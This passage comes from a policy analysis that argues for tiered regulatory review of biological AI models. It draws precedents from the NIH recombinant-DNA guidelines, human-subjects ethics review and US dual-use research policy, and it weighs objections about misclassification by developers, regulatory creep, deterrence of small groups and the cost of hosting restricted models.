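American biologists have worked under a broad rule with graded requirements for half a century. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some worried that they might create a new disease. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that covered nearly every such experiment at the institutions it funded. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of containment.

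The early rules caused delays, for example in the race to produce insulin from bacteria. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified, so it had to destroy the clones and repeat the work. The next year a Harvard group took its experiments on the human gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. Meanwhile a team that included scientists from the company Genentech used a synthetic gene, which the rules restricted less, and produced human insulin first.

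NIH soon began to loosen the rules. A revision in December 1978 exempted five classes of experiment, and further changes in 1980 and 1981 exempted most work in a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. By the early 1980s most recombinant-DNA experiments needed no approval in advance. NIH made these changes after researchers tested some of the fears directly. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus was.

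Kennesaw State University's *Classification Summary Page for NIH Guidelines* (2021) shows the levels of review that grew out of these revisions. A few experiments need approval from both NIH and the local biosafety committee, others need only the committee's approval, and others can begin as soon as the researcher notifies the committee. The rest are exempt. The experiments that need only notice include work with up to two thirds of the genome of a virus that infects animals or plants, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Non-Exempt Experiments Summarized from the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

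NIH went on to loosen the highest level of review as well. NIH (2018) proposed ending its national advisory committee's review of human gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into patients, and NIH (2019) put the change into effect the following April, 43 years after the first guidelines.

No exempted experiment is publicly known to have caused an outbreak. That supports the decision to exempt them, but it doesn't show that the early reviews prevented anything, since the experiments may have been safe all along. The parallel with AI models is also imperfect. An exemption for work with a weakened bacterium stays valid if the bacterium can't survive outside the laboratory, but an exemption for a protein language model could become unsafe as soon as someone fine-tunes the model on pathogen data.

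NIH is still adding lighter steps. Its current guidelines don't allow delegated review, so a full committee must decide every experiment that needs approval. The August 2026 draft of a replacement would let one or a few members approve certain classes of work on the committee's behalf, including research with well-understood cell lines and with toxins that the government doesn't specially control (NIH, 2026). The same draft would extend the rules to all biohazards. NIH is therefore proposing the trade that defenders of a breadth trigger suggest, a broader rule with a lighter path for low-risk cases.

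### Research on people: exempt, expedited and full review

The rules for research on human subjects offer the other precedent. The US government began requiring ethics boards to review federally funded studies in 1974, and in January 1981 it introduced three routes:

- *Full review*, in which a board of at least five members discusses the study at a meeting.
- *Expedited review*, in which the chair or an experienced member decides alone. This route is for studies on a published list that pose no more than minimal risk. The reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can reject one.
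- *Exemption*, which covers many surveys, classroom studies and analyses of existing data.

A revision that took effect in January 2019 added more exemptions and ended routine annual reviews for most minimal-risk studies. As with recombinant DNA, the government kept a broad definition of what the rule covers and made it easier for work to be exempted.

Most researchers with exempt studies still have to fill in a form and wait for staff to confirm the exemption, though, because federal officials have long advised universities not to let researchers declare their own studies exempt. In 2015 the government proposed an online tool that would grant exemptions automatically based on a researcher's answers to questions. It dropped the idea from the final rule in 2017, partly because nobody had yet built the tool, so people couldn't evaluate it. A regulator that wanted to rely on RAND's calculator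 would face a similar difficulty.

The system shows that thousands of committees can sort a large volume of research. There is much less evidence on safety. GAO reported in January 2023 that the country had about 2,300 of these committees and that the federal agencies in charge had not measured how well they protected participants. There also appear to be no complete national figures on how long each route takes. The sorting may work well, but this is hard to prove even after more than 40 years, and a regulator of biological models should expect the same problem.

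Mistakes can also be harder to correct with models than with surveys. A board that wrongly exempts a survey may harm participants, but it can stop the study. If a regulator wrongly clears a model and the developer publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. That is a reason to allow fewer ways to avoid full review for open-weight models, even if it means more unnecessary reviews.

### Dual-use policy went the other way

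US policy on dual-use research was narrow at first. From 2012 it applied only to work with 15 listed agents and toxins, so a scientist who used none of them had nothing more to check under the policy.

The 2024 policy kept a list but lengthened it to include, according to the Congressional Research Service, every pathogen and toxin on the government's register of especially dangerous ones. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* offered only voluntary guidance for computer models.

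The policy never took effect. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* criticizes the reversal for wasting hundreds of hours of preparation by biosafety officers and scientists.

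The July 2026 policy dropped the list. The United States Government describes the change as a move from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach", in which coverage depends on what the research could lead to, whatever the organism. The policy excludes results that experts would consider possible but highly unlikely. This approach can cover a dangerous experiment on a virus that nobody thought to list, and the best argument for a breadth trigger is that it can also cover dangers nobody thought to list.

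In May 2025, experts interviewed by the journal *Science* called the order behind the policy vague and overly broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. When the policy came out, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, told the same journal that agencies might apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought its purpose was to discourage research on infectious disease in general. SEJ quotes both. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories of research broadly and that shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

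Some of this anger is about the ban on funding, which a breadth trigger would not include, so the complaints are only partly evidence against broad rules. But they do show that a short first step can still be burdensome. Under the July policy, most scientists only have to attest that their work is not dangerous, but to do so they have to judge the consequences of an experiment. The old question was about 15 named agents, and a microbiologist could answer it in a minute. A scientist who deliberately answers the new one falsely can lose years of federal funding. The recombinant-DNA exemptions are easier to use because they describe particular kinds of experiment. A breadth trigger with a vague boundary would need similarly specific exemptions.

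### Objections to the ladder

#### Developers may misclassify their own models

Some developers will want to avoid review, and others won't know enough to answer correctly. Carter and Butchello say a good risk assessment needs knowledge of how people make biological weapons and what usually stops them, which many developers lack.

The regulator can ask developers for facts at the first steps and leave the judgement to specialists. A protein designer may not know whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but does know which databases went into it. Spot checks would help with dishonest answers. In the worked example, 120 models a year leave the review process before a specialist reads about them. Checking a tenth of those for ten hours each would take 120 hours, so the whole system would still need less than one full-time reviewer.

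Spot checks of that size would find only about a tenth of the errors, so their main value is to discourage lying. Neither measure helps if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed. A full review might not find it either, but it would give experts a chance to look.

#### Broad duties tend to grow

A light first step could grow more demanding over time, as when a one-page notice becomes a ten-page one. The Congressional Research Service notes that many universities chose to have their biosafety committees review more kinds of experiment than the NIH guidelines require. Kennesaw State University requires its researchers to register even exempt experiments. Once a university has a committee, it can easily ask that committee to review any new concern.

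The history of recombinant DNA research is the best answer to the concern that light requirements will grow, because federal requirements there shrank for decades. They shrank because experiments had shown that much of the work was safe and because NIH could amend its guidelines without asking Congress. Those reasons may not apply to AI models. A regulator of biological models would need similar freedom and a steady supply of test results. The rule could also make it harder to expand the requirements by fixing the length of the notice, or by having the notice requirement expire after a few years unless the regulator shows that the notices have led reviewers to models they would otherwise have missed.

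#### Uncertainty deters small groups

A doctoral student may give up on releasing a model because the form could lead to a full review, even if the form itself takes only an hour. The average burden in the worked example doesn't include this deterrent effect. Half the developers in the example spend only an hour, but before filing, all of them face the possibility of a full review. The abandoned 2024 policy is another reason for caution, because people who prepared for it early wasted their time.

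A deadline for the regulator would help, with automatic clearance if it doesn't reply in time. The July 2026 policy has no such clearance. For biological models, automatic clearance would be reasonable at the notice and self-assessment steps, where most models are harmless. It would be much riskier during full review, where a suspect model could be released irreversibly because the regulator was too busy to reply. The regulator could also publish examples of models it has cleared, so that developers of similar models know what to expect. Written clearance should protect a developer who answered honestly from punishment if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

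#### Academic groups can't afford access limits

Rivera, writing for EBRC, argues that managed access would require an academic group to build and run an online service, probably without extra money or staff, and to decide which strangers to trust. Users often can't fine-tune a model offered this way or connect it to their own programs. Rivera concludes that managed access is not the right control for today's models and wants the government to work out which threats matter before anyone imposes it.

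Carter and Butchello accept much of the complaint about cost. In their case studies, small organisations worried about hosting and legal fees, while staff at US national laboratories were confident that they could host even very large models. Carter and Butchello propose that funders provide cheap or free hosting. Rivera similarly proposes that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host the riskiest future models. The two sides therefore disagree more about when to restrict access than about who should pay.

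A ladder also limits how many groups have this problem. In the worked example, access limits apply to three of the 150 models each year. Restricted models accumulate because the duty lasts as long as people use them. After five years there would be 15, and the yearly checks would take 600 hours instead of 120. If hosting one model cost $100,000 a year (an invented figure), hosting all 15 would cost $1.5 million a year. A government could afford that, but a few laboratories would struggle to pay their share without help.

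Restricted models can be harder to publish because many journals and funders expect scientists to share code and data, but editors have sometimes accepted limited sharing. For a study in *Science* about evading DNA screening, Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, arranged tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. Some hosting services also let users fine-tune a model on their own data without seeing its weights, and these services can monitor the data users add.

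Government hosting would not suit everyone. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Researchers abroad may be reluctant to depend on an American laboratory. Checks based on institutional reputation also tend to favour rich, established universities over newer groups in poorer countries. An independent international host could avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to fund it and decide whom it should trust.
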